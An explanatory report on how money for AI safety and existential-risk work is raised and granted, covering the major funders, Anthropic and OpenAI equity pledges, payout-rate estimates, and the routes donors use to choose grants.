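# How new donors fund work on existential risk from AI, and what responsible giving requires

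## Existential-risk philanthropy and its new donors

Existential-risk philanthropy is charitable giving meant to reduce the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, and donors have since applied it to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). With AI, the fear is roughly that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that someone will use such systems to do harm on an unprecedented scale.

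AI safety work is research, policy, advocacy and training meant to prevent catastrophe from AI. It is a little broader than work on existential risk, because humanity could recover from some catastrophes that kill a great many people. The available totals do not separate the two, so figures for this field nearly always cover all AI safety work.

These grants support nonprofit research groups and university laboratories that study how to test, understand and control AI systems. They also support policy institutes that draft rules and advise governments, advocacy groups that campaign for such rules, and training programmes that bring new people into the field. One such programme, BlueDot Impact, began in 2022 with courses on AI safety. Individuals also receive grants, for example from the Long-Term Future Fund, which dates from 2017 and gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to independent researchers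 and new projects. Grantmakers are the people or bodies that investigate projects and decide or recommend who gets donors' money. The roles of grantmaker and recipient overlap. BlueDot, for example, receives money from the field's largest grantmaker and began making small grants of its own in 2026.

### Two fortunes and a small field

Most existential-risk funding so far has come from very few people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. It partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007 to find out where a donation helps most. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of that partnership. It has given more than $8 billion since 2014 across global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community, according to an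 Associated Press story carried by KSL.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its members took up existential risk early because they reasoned that preventing a disaster that would end or cripple humanity's future is worth a great deal even if the disaster is unlikely, and that hardly anyone else was funding the work. Governments and ordinary foundations showed little interest, so one couple's funding did much to create the field.

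The other long-standing funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Since 2019 Tallinn has given largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses the S-process, in which several funders rank projects or evaluators and software divides the cost of shared choices. Tallinn's stated priorities lean towards restricting AI and include data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. A third large funder, the FTX Future Fund, started in 2022 and closed the same year when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

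The table lists the main funders as of August 2026. For funders that work on several causes, it includes only their AI safety grants and staff.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 |
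| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Two other funds are smaller. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, has raised $30 million over three years, or about $10 million a year, but has not reported how much it has paid out. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has not published a payout report for a long time, gives perhaps $3 million a year.

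Many of these numbers are rough. Coefficient Giving's $400 million for 2025 is the sum of the grants listed publicly in two of its funds. Its unpublished grants would raise the figure by an unknown amount, but its giving to all causes totaled around $1 billion. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and the running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The $350 million in the table is roughly double that $177 million gain, which assumes the second half of the year matches the first. Manifund's figure is also a doubled half-year total. SFF announced a range of $20 million to $40 million, and the table uses the midpoint. Macroscopic's $100 million comes from a job advertisement, and BlueDot's $4 million comes from a stated plan to increase its grants tenfold from $400,000.

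The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large entries because it is partly guesswork. The foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the summer and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026.

With those warnings, the grants in the table total about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The true totals are somewhat lower because the table counts some money twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes a grant. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 2025 total and a bit over half of the 2026 total. So funding may have more than tripled in a year, and the field depends slightly less on one grantmaker. The 2025 grants still equal less than 0.1% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity that year.

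### Anthropic's founders and staff

The new money comes mainly from two companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. The listing gave a market value to charitable promises that the company and its people had made earlier. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of these promises, which differ considerably.

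Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal equity. The Associated Press values that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private share price to value the founders' combined holdings at about $99 billion and the pledge at just under $80 billion. The founders had not promised any more in the meantime, but the share price had risen. It can also fall, as it did when the stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later.

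In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much in any year, or to whom. A lock-up also bars the founders from selling most of their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, though a portion becomes eligible for release at around 180 days.

The employees' money is more certain. Anthropic has matched shares that staff pledge to charity, three to one for early employees and one to one for later ones, and about half of the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's match would add about $53 billion, at a share price of $95. According to *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company has reserved more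 than 550 million shares to honour pledges made before September 30. Those shares are worth about $52 billion at the same price, so the estimate of the match looks sound. The $23 billion still depends on employees following through on their pledges.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them pledged all of the $23 billion, the mean pledge is nearly $9 million before the match, though early hires must hold far more than that and recent ones far less. These employees are a new kind of donor in this field. They number in the hundreds or thousands, most have full-time jobs, and each has a sum that would once have made them a notable funder of AI safety work.

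Much of the staff money will pass through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them make grants at any time. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The law sets no minimum annual payout from the accounts, which philanthropy scholars have long debated. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. The staff lock-up lasts up to 180 days but could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Little of this wealth has therefore reached operating charities yet.

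Anthropic also gives as a company. In October 2026 it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns, and it has put 5 percent of its shares there. Canelakes values the stake at about $74 billion, using the closing price on the third day of trading, and Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises by half. TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion combines this fund with the staff pledges and the match, at $95 a share. At the listing price, the total is about $136 billion. Neither figure includes the $112 billion the founders have promised. With that added to the lower figure, the people and programmes around Anthropic have promised roughly $250 billion.

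Some of Anthropic's spending related to AI risk is not charity. In 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and it counts the money as policy spending.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. A restructuring completed in October 2025 left that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of a for-profit company whose board it appoints. According to extracts from a New York Times report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares.

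*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the same stake at $130 billion, which is 26 percent of a $500 billion company. Estimates from spring 2026 value the company at $850 billion and the stake at $220 billion. The $167 billion figure is the most reliable because it comes from a tax filing and includes the share rights, but it is nearly a year old.

Unlike the Anthropic founders' wealth, this money already belongs to a charity, so nobody can decide to keep it, but the foundation can still choose how fast to give it away. On completing the restructuring, the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its name for technical work on AI's risks. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, none of it for AI safety by the August 2026 count. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese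 account of the same tax filing, reports that the foundation then approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million. That is a large sum for almost any foundation, but at that rate approving the full $25 billion would take about 17 years.

OpenAI's employees are another source of donations, though present evidence suggests a smaller one. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes how the company let current and former staff donate vested shares in November 2025, after earlier rounds in 2021 and 2022. Staff had complained about the wait, partly because Anthropic was offering to match such gifts, and they had little time to decide.

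### Donors outside the AI companies

Several funders in the table have money that did not come from employment at either company. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund academic research on AI safety through Schmidt Sciences, whose wider AI programme focuses more on speeding up useful applications. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced ones, and it also invests for profit in these areas. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, set up the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in 2026 with initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, so it is mainly a new channel for existing donors' money.

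Longview's growth is probably the best sign that more individuals are giving. The firm directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, and nearly three times that in the first half of 2026, months before Anthropic's listing. However, its totals combine many donors, so they don't show how much of the increase came from people alarmed by AI rather than people enriched by it.

The line between older and newer donors is blurry. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. The field's oldest large fortune now depends partly on Anthropic's share price, as its newest does.

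### Ransohoff's estimate

How much giving all this adds up to per year is a separate question from how much the shares are worth, and the best-known answer comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, put the likely addition at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The essay dates from May, before the Anthropic listing, and the calculation is short enough to follow in full. It starts with three pools of assets:

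- The OpenAI Foundation: 26 percent of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders: 13 percent of a company worth $900 billion, times the 80 percent they have pledged, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees: an earlier estimate had put $20 billion to $40 billion in their donor-advised funds when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling with the company's value would give roughly $50 billion to $100 billion, and Ransohoff took $60 billion to be careful.

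The pools total $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed the donors would want to spend 10 percent of that a year if they could find good things to fund, which yields $37 billion. The 10 percent is a judgement based on average yearly payouts, which are 5 to 9 percent of assets for foundations and 20 to 25 percent for donor-advised funds. For the upper figure, Ransohoff assumed both companies would double in value and raised the rate to 15 percent, since donors worried about AI might give faster. That yields $111 billion, which the essay rounds to about $100 billion.

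Ransohoff calls the result target spending, meaning the amount donors would want to give, and says it could be lower if the companies do poorly, the listings are delayed, or donors become cautious. The range would increase American giving, now around $600 billion a year, by 6 to 17 percent.

The inputs have changed since May, but the total has not changed much. If the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion at a company value of $1.5 trillion, they hold a little over 9 percent of Anthropic. That is well below the 13 percent in the essay, but the higher valuation more than makes up for it. With Anthropic's shares valued at the listing price and the OpenAI Foundation's assets taken from its tax filing, the total is about $415 billion: $167 billion in the foundation, $112 billion from the founders, about $66 billion from staff and the match, and $70 billion in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund,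 which did not exist in May. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, gave a similar estimate of "perhaps $400 billion" in a July debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*.

The assets exist, at least on paper, and the disagreement is mostly about the payout rate, the share of charitable assets given away in a year. On $400 billion, each percentage point of payout is $4 billion a year.

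| Payout rate | Giving per year from $400 billion | Where the rate comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | $40 billion | Ransohoff's assumption |
| 5 percent | $20 billion | Roughly the legal minimum for a US private foundation |
| 1 to 1.5 percent | $4 to $6 billion | What wealthy people have given in the past, according to Reich |

The first row and the low end of the last row differ by a factor of ten, which probably matters more than anything about the share prices.

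Berger thinks 10 percent is "not a crazy assumption" for these donors but warns that the range of possible outcomes is wide, because the total depends on two volatile companies and no surge like this has happened before. Reich is more willing to believe that the figure could be badly wrong in either direction. Reich points out that during the two earlier waves of American fortunes, public campaigns urged the rich to give, but their rate of giving stayed about flat. Advisers steer newly rich clients towards donor-advised funds and family foundations, where money can sit for years. Reich argues that the figure could also be higher, because people in AI say they expect it to transform the world within ten or twenty years, and anyone who believes that has a strong reason to spend before then.

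The historical rate needs some care, though. Reich's 1 to 1.5 percent describes what wealthy people give as a share of their fortunes, while Ransohoff's 10 percent applies to money already set aside for charity. The low rate fits the Anthropic founders quite well, because their pledged shares are still their own property. It fits the employees' accounts poorly: money in a donor-advised fund can go nowhere except to charity, and Berger puts the average payout from such funds at around 20 percent. (Reich replies that the industry publishes no account-by-account figures, so a few people who empty their accounts quickly may hide many who never do.)

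One can instead apply a suitable payout rate to each pool. Five percent from the OpenAI Foundation is about $8 billion, 20 percent from the employees' accounts and the match is $13 billion, and 1.5 percent from the founders is under $2 billion. This estimate excludes the Public Benefit Fund, which has announced no timetable. The total is about $23 billion a year, or around $13 billion if the employees' accounts paid out only 5 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that $37 billion is too high for the first few years, and that giving by a few thousand Anthropic employees affects the near-term total more than the founders' much larger pledge.

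Even 5 percent may overestimate the foundation's yearly giving. It is legally a public charity, so the minimum payout for private foundations does not apply to it, although Berger expects that it eventually will. One billion dollars in eight months is a yearly rate of about 0.9 percent of the assets in its tax filing, at the bottom of Reich's range. A new institution with few staff could hardly have started faster, so this rate is a poor guide to its giving in 2028. But it does show that a long time can pass between acquiring wealth and giving it away.

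People who work in philanthropy have mostly been less enthusiastic about the new donors than the technology press. An adviser writing in Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) recalls the same excitement over the Giving Pledge, then donor-advised funds, then MacKenzie Scott's gifts, and expects this wave too to be less transformative than people hope. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", though he sees reasons for this group to feel more urgency than earlier ones. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomes Anthropic's fund but finds the plans too abstract to discuss. In the same article, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accuses the company of playing games.

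The record of past waves is a good reason to doubt that the founders' pledge predicts what they will spend. It is a weaker reason to doubt the OpenAI Foundation or the employees' match, because past waves had nothing quite like a charity that owns a quarter of a giant company or an employer that gives up to three shares for every one its staff donate. The dependence on two share prices seems the more serious objection, and it applies to every pool at once.

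### How much will go to existential risk

All these totals include every kind of charity. The share that will go to preventing catastrophe from AI is unknown, and the limited evidence on it conflicts.

There is only one fairly direct clue about where the employees' money will go. According to UA.News, TechCrunch interviewed staff and institutions and concluded that it will probably go to organisations connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research. But much of the giving that effective altruism inspires goes to global health and animals, and charities in those fields are courting the same people. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing shaped the movement, told the Associated Press that this is a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

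Anthropic's fund looks less promising for existential risk than its size suggests. Olson reports that the company says much of its public-benefit work, including AI safety research, will continue inside the company, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Anthropic gave the example of addressing AI's effect on jobs, possibly through direct payments to groups of people. Among the founders, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, spoke in May of disease research and of sharing prosperity around the world, and at least one co-founder plans a gift to a federal savings programme for children.

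The OpenAI Foundation names AI resilience as one of its three initial priority programmes, alongside life sciences. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, though the effects on young people have little to do with extinction. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that in May the foundation gave $250 million to the study of AI's effects on jobs and the economy. That equals the funder table's estimate of the total the foundation might spend on AI safety in 2026. The same article notes that neither Anthropic nor the foundation has published a detailed plan for its main funds.

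Existing grantmakers cannot decide how the new donors will give. Asked how far those donors would defer to organisations like Coefficient Giving, Berger guessed well under half, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own choices. Berger still expects historically large increases in giving for AI safety in particular.

Even a small share of the new donors' giving would change the field. One percent of $40 billion is $400 million, as much as all the AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving published for 2025. If donors give only $5 billion a year, they would have to direct 8 percent of it to AI safety to reach the same sum. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants made up about 40 percent of its total giving in 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation's share for 2026 is estimated at about a quarter. Nobody has shown that the new donors will give in similar proportions, but if they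 did and gave $20 billion a year, AI safety work would receive between $5 billion and $8 billion, several times the $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

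## How donors choose grants: alone, through advisers, through funds and in joint rounds

An Anthropic employee with several million dollars to give and a full-time job can choose grants in five main ways. They can pick charities alone, work with an adviser, pay into a pooled fund, give budgets to individuals who make grants on their own judgement (regranting), or join a round in which several donors share the cost of projects they all like. These routes differ mainly in who decides and how much of the donor's time they take.

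| Route | Who picks the grants | Fee | Donor's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct gifts | The donor | None | About 50 hours for a full set of grants, often more |
| Adviser (Longview) | The donor, from the adviser's recommendations | None advertised | An introductory call, then as much as the donor likes |
| Pooled fund (Longview) | The fund's managers | None advertised | Little, once the donor has chosen a fund |
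| Regranting (Manifund) | Individuals with their own budgets | 5 percent for large donors | Little, once the donor has chosen the individuals |
| Joint round (Lightcone Commons) | The donor, or evaluators the donor trusts | 3 percent, plus 2 percent for money that evaluators direct | 2 to 50 hours |

### Reich's trilemma

Rob Reich, who has spent time with wealthy people in Silicon Valley for about 15 years, said in the Asterisk debate that they want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend the money within their lifetimes, and don't want a huge staff. He calls this a trilemma because a donor can usually have only two of the three.

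Before a donor can make a good grant, somebody has to find the project, check the people running it and estimate how much money it can use. Doing that carefully for a whole fortune within one lifetime takes many staff, so a donor with few staff has to either give slowly or accept worse grants.

How much this matters depends on the size of the fortune. Coefficient Giving expects to make roughly $14 million in AI safety grants per staff member in 2026. At that ratio, Anthropic's founders would need about 260 people to give away $112 billion over 30 years, which is the kind of institution Reich's donors dread. An employee giving away $9 million would need less than a year of one person's time. Most of the new donors therefore don't face the full trilemma, and their difficulty is finding one or two people whose judgement they trust.

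Reich's solution is to give large sums to organisations that pool money from many donors, such as Coefficient Giving or Blue Meridian. These organisations employ the staff, so the donor doesn't have to. For donors who can't decide whom to trust, Reich suggests giving a substantial share of their money to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, rather than leaving it in a donor-advised fund.

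Donors who delegate the work still carry some of the burden. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had one of the most capable grantmaking staffs in the world at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Yet in the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz described deferring to others on new areas for a long time, "until it became too much". Every area took some of his own energy, and he found it hardest to keep defending those in which he lacked conviction.

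### Giving directly

A donor who gives directly pays no fee, needs nobody's agreement and can give within days. The main drawback is the time it takes. In *Lightcone Commons*, the July 2026 announcement of a platform for joint rounds, Habryka recommends about 50 hours for a donor who wants to read applications, question organisations and put together a set of grants. That figure applies only if somebody else has already collected the applications.

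Habryka thinks most philanthropists choose grants badly, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, so donors can't simply trust what they say. Many of the most effective grants are small, information about recipients is scattered, and it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation can use. Donors who notice the problem tend to put a relative or an old friend in charge, who may not share the donor's aims or know the field.

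Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) four times, is similarly pessimistic. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) expects new donors by default to favour safe choices that are easy to explain and to miss small or strange ones. He expects some to be preyed on or to let people with other interests take over their decisions, and many to hold on to the money for a long time. He also thinks a wise donor will worry that starting to give money away will make normal friendships and honest conversations impossible.

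Habryka runs the joint round and Zvi evaluates for it, so both have a stake in that alternative, and neither gives a failure rate. But the mechanisms they describe are plausible, and the first two (overselling and scattered information) apply to any donor with a lot of money to give and little time to decide where.

Donors who choose alone can still use other people's research. Zvi published long guides to nonprofits in 2024 and 2025 and planned another for 2026. In December, Zvi and Chen (2026) said there had been no time to update the guide. A donor who relies on a free guide written by one busy person risks finding it out of date.

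### Gaps left by the largest funder

A gift to a project that Coefficient Giving would have paid for anyway mostly saves Coefficient Giving money. New donors therefore look for work that it can't or won't fund, or won't reach in time.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, mapped these gaps in December 2024 after serving as an evaluator for SFF. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures had just left several areas, which together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants. Todd's list included:

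- many Republican-leaning think tanks;
- work on digital sentience, meaning whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, and on regulating explosive economic growth;
- outreach to high school students;
- the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning, which includes Lightcone (Habryka's organisation) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

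Todd guessed that organisations in the neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that in SFF's 2024 round they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than elsewhere. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar that a funder will accept. If the bar is twice as high for one group, a new donor's grant to the best project that just misses it should achieve nearly twice as much per dollar as a grant to the weakest project funded elsewhere.

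The multiplier is one evaluator's judgement from one round, but it had some influence. A reader replied to Todd that the post had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly.

The funding gap for work that Good Ventures declined is smaller now. In October 2025, Good Ventures reopened to research on digital minds and, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Moskovitz also plans to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone was on Todd's list, and two of the platform's evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from MIRI. Moskovitz's money won't necessarily go to Lightcone or MIRI, because funders on the platform choose whose recommendations to follow.

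A donor should ask why the large funder declined a project. Moskovitz attributed the 2024 exits to limits on "energy, attention, stress, political influence", all of which were scarcer for him than money. Habryka objected that the dropped areas were central to the community behind most of the field's impact. Neither said the exits happened because particular projects were bad, although Moskovitz lacked conviction about some areas, so another donor may find good projects among those dropped. Donors have more reason to be cautious about a project that Coefficient Giving's staff investigated and rated below their bar. Todd thought some of these might still be worth funding, because the staff can be wrong. But a donor who backs rejected projects without learning the reasons will fund many that deserved rejection.

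Some organisations need other donors because of who the largest funder is. Todd estimated that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear under American influence, and noted that some projects in China could take money only from Chinese citizens. Organisations without these constraints still often received 80 percent of their budget from one donor, so a gift from someone else made them less vulnerable if that donor changed its mind. Newer funders reduce that dependence, but money from Anthropic or OpenAI staff does little for a policy group that needs to be independent of AI companies.

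Small and urgent grants are probably still underfunded. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything that had to happen fast. A staff member responsible for $14 million a year would have to make more than one $250,000 grant a week to spend it all, and the pressure to make larger grants grows with the budget. Todd suggested that smaller donors act like angel investors, finding promising groups early and passing them on to the large funder once they have some results.

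The law bars foundations from funding political campaigns, so individuals have to fund them. The donor-advised funds that will hold much of the Anthropic staff money can't give to campaigns either, which suggests that the gap in political funding will persist even if other gaps close. More kinds of funders can support some related work. For example, SFF's 2024 round gave $1.6 million to the Center for AI Safety's political Action Fund, which received nothing from Open Philanthropy. Todd thought the Action Fund could use more money.

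Political giving also exposes the donor personally. Moskovitz named anxiety about retribution for political work as one of the costs that money doesn't cover.

### Advisers

Longview Philanthropy has advised major donors since 2018. Its full service is for people who give more than $1 million a year, and includes educating them about AI, biosecurity or nuclear policy, introducing them to experts and other philanthropists, recommending grants, checking recipients, helping with the paperwork and assessing the results. The firm mainly targets new donors wealthy enough for the Giving Pledge, the public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth.

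In 2025 Longview added a lighter service for people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI work and already accept the case for it. They get a call with the chief executive or a grantmaker, the AI team's top recommendations and access to a private fund. Longview tries to match donors with grants that suit their country or industry, and it looks for the same kinds of gaps as Todd did. It argues that a donation that fills one of these gaps can be several times more valuable than the same amount from an existing donor. That is close to Todd's range, but Longview has an interest in making the claim because it is seeking clients.

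The donor makes the final decision but mostly sees the projects the adviser brings. This is the main weakness of using an adviser, because a new donor can't easily tell which good projects were left out.

Longview depends partly on money from the largest funder, whose gaps it helps donors fill. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it about $16 million in general support in October 2024, in addition to another general grant of $4 million. There is no sign that the grants have changed Longview's advice, and Moskovitz has said repeatedly that he would welcome more independent donors. Still, a donor who wants a second opinion on Coefficient Giving's priorities may not get a very different one from Longview.

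Longview had two AI grantmakers when it launched the lighter service, six at the end of 2025, and 13 AI safety staff by August 2026. Even so, its expected total for 2026 is about $27 million per staff member, nearly twice the figure for Coefficient Giving. Some of its clients may do part of the work themselves, but the ratio suggests that new donors are arriving faster than Longview can hire.

Coefficient Giving also regularly recommends grants to donors other than Good Ventures, so Todd told anyone giving $250,000 a year or more to contact it. This gives a new donor access to the largest research staff in the field, but it means relying on the same judgement that directs most of the existing money.

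### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, donors let managers choose the grants and often learn the details only afterwards. This route takes the least work, and it used to be the obvious choice for small donors. In August 2022, Longview launched a fund that anyone could join. More than 2,000 donors contributed, and it granted over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) announces that the fund is closing, with a final round for donations received by September 30, 2026.

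The reason given is that running a public fund well takes sustained attention and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. One new client giving $2 million would bring in more. So the arrival of very rich donors has left small donors with fewer options, although other public funds, such as Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, remain open.

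Longview's private fund has fared better. It raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $620,000 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Only prospective donors of more than $100,000 can read the fund's report. Longview considers this privacy an advantage because it lets the fund support riskier or confidential projects. But outsiders can't check the grants, and donors who join have to judge the fund largely by what its managers choose to disclose.

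A donor who trusts an adviser still has to choose among its funds. One commenter on Longview's 2025 appeal endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, expecting the latter to recruit people to study whether today's systems are conscious rather than how digital minds might shape the distant future. The fund's manager shared most of the commenter's aims, including the focus on the long-term future, but replied that broader research and recruitment were among the best ways to achieve them.

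Funds also differ greatly in size. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the organization's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave just over $1 million to AI projects in those six months. A single $5 million donation would be nearly five times that amount, and the managers of such a fund might have to change how they work.

### *The Foundation Layer*

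Some donors want a strategy before they choose a route. Tyler John, who works on AI grants at the Effective Institutions Project, wrote *The Foundation Layer* for them. The guide argues that there is a meaningful chance of AI that can do everything humans can within a few years, and that philanthropists should prepare for three threats: loss of human control, new weapons or other dangerous technologies, and an extreme concentration of power. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five areas for grants:

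1. **Alignment science**, which is research to make AI reliably follow instructions.
2. **Nonproliferation**, meaning technology that keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading and checks whether countries comply with treaties.
3. **Defensive technology** against pandemics that someone creates with AI's help.
4. **Distribution of power**, through audits of AI models, human oversight of advanced systems, AI tools that help people coordinate, and the design of economic institutions.
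5. **Talent and infrastructure** for the other four.

Alignment science addresses loss of control, nonproliferation and defence address misuse, and the fourth area addresses concentration of power. A donor can use the list to notice an imbalance, such as funding only technical research.

The list doesn't identify where the next dollar would be most useful. Todd's 2024 post says who lacks money but has no overall theory of what the field needs, and a donor would want both. The guide's opening text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer*, also says that the problems have "mostly clear, tractable solutions". That seems too optimistic for alignment science, where nobody has a proven method for controlling systems far more capable than people.

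John manages a fund that makes grants in these five areas, so the guide is partly a fundraising document. It includes an appendix on getting started and a chapter on political giving and for-profit investment, which most charitable funds leave out.

### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives money to a host organisation, which splits it into budgets for individuals called regrantors, who each make grants without a committee's approval. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a much larger scale in 2022.

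Manifund raised $2.25 million for 2025 and gave each regrantor at least $100,000, mostly for early grants of $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). Money could reach a recipient's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,000, far less than a large foundation would consider worth the paperwork.

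Manifund (2025) argues for regranting partly on the grounds that a committee will usually reject a proposal that one expert loves and three find odd, while a regrantor can fund it alone and take responsibility for the result. Regrantors can also approach somebody who hasn't applied and offer money on the spot. Staff at large funders handle hundreds of grants and often have no time to advise recipients afterwards.

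A donor who gives $50,000 or more can help Manifund choose regrantors who share the donor's values. Large donors pay a 5 percent fee. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. It sometimes lets regrantors fund projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, after a stricter review, but generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes one success. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus grew, merged with an organisation called Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant that funder had made. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* adds the example of Neuronpedia, which began as a proposal for $2,500 and became a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study what happens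 inside AI models. That article is aimed at donors who might regrant their own money and would benefit from other regrantors' proposals and company.

Manifund argues that a few large successes can justify the whole programme because most of the value in such giving comes from a few grants. That is a reasonable way to judge early-stage grants, but a fundraiser selected these successes from 331 grants. The $160 million shows that a larger funder came to share the regrantors' opinion, but not that the research has reduced any risk. Timaeus might also have found its first $143,000 elsewhere. Neuronpedia is somewhat better evidence, since other people use it.

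The regrantors' choices are not entirely independent either. Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and two other regrantors added money partly because of Hubinger's endorsement. Relying on another regrantor's judgment can be efficient, but if that judgment is wrong, several regrantors make the same mistake.

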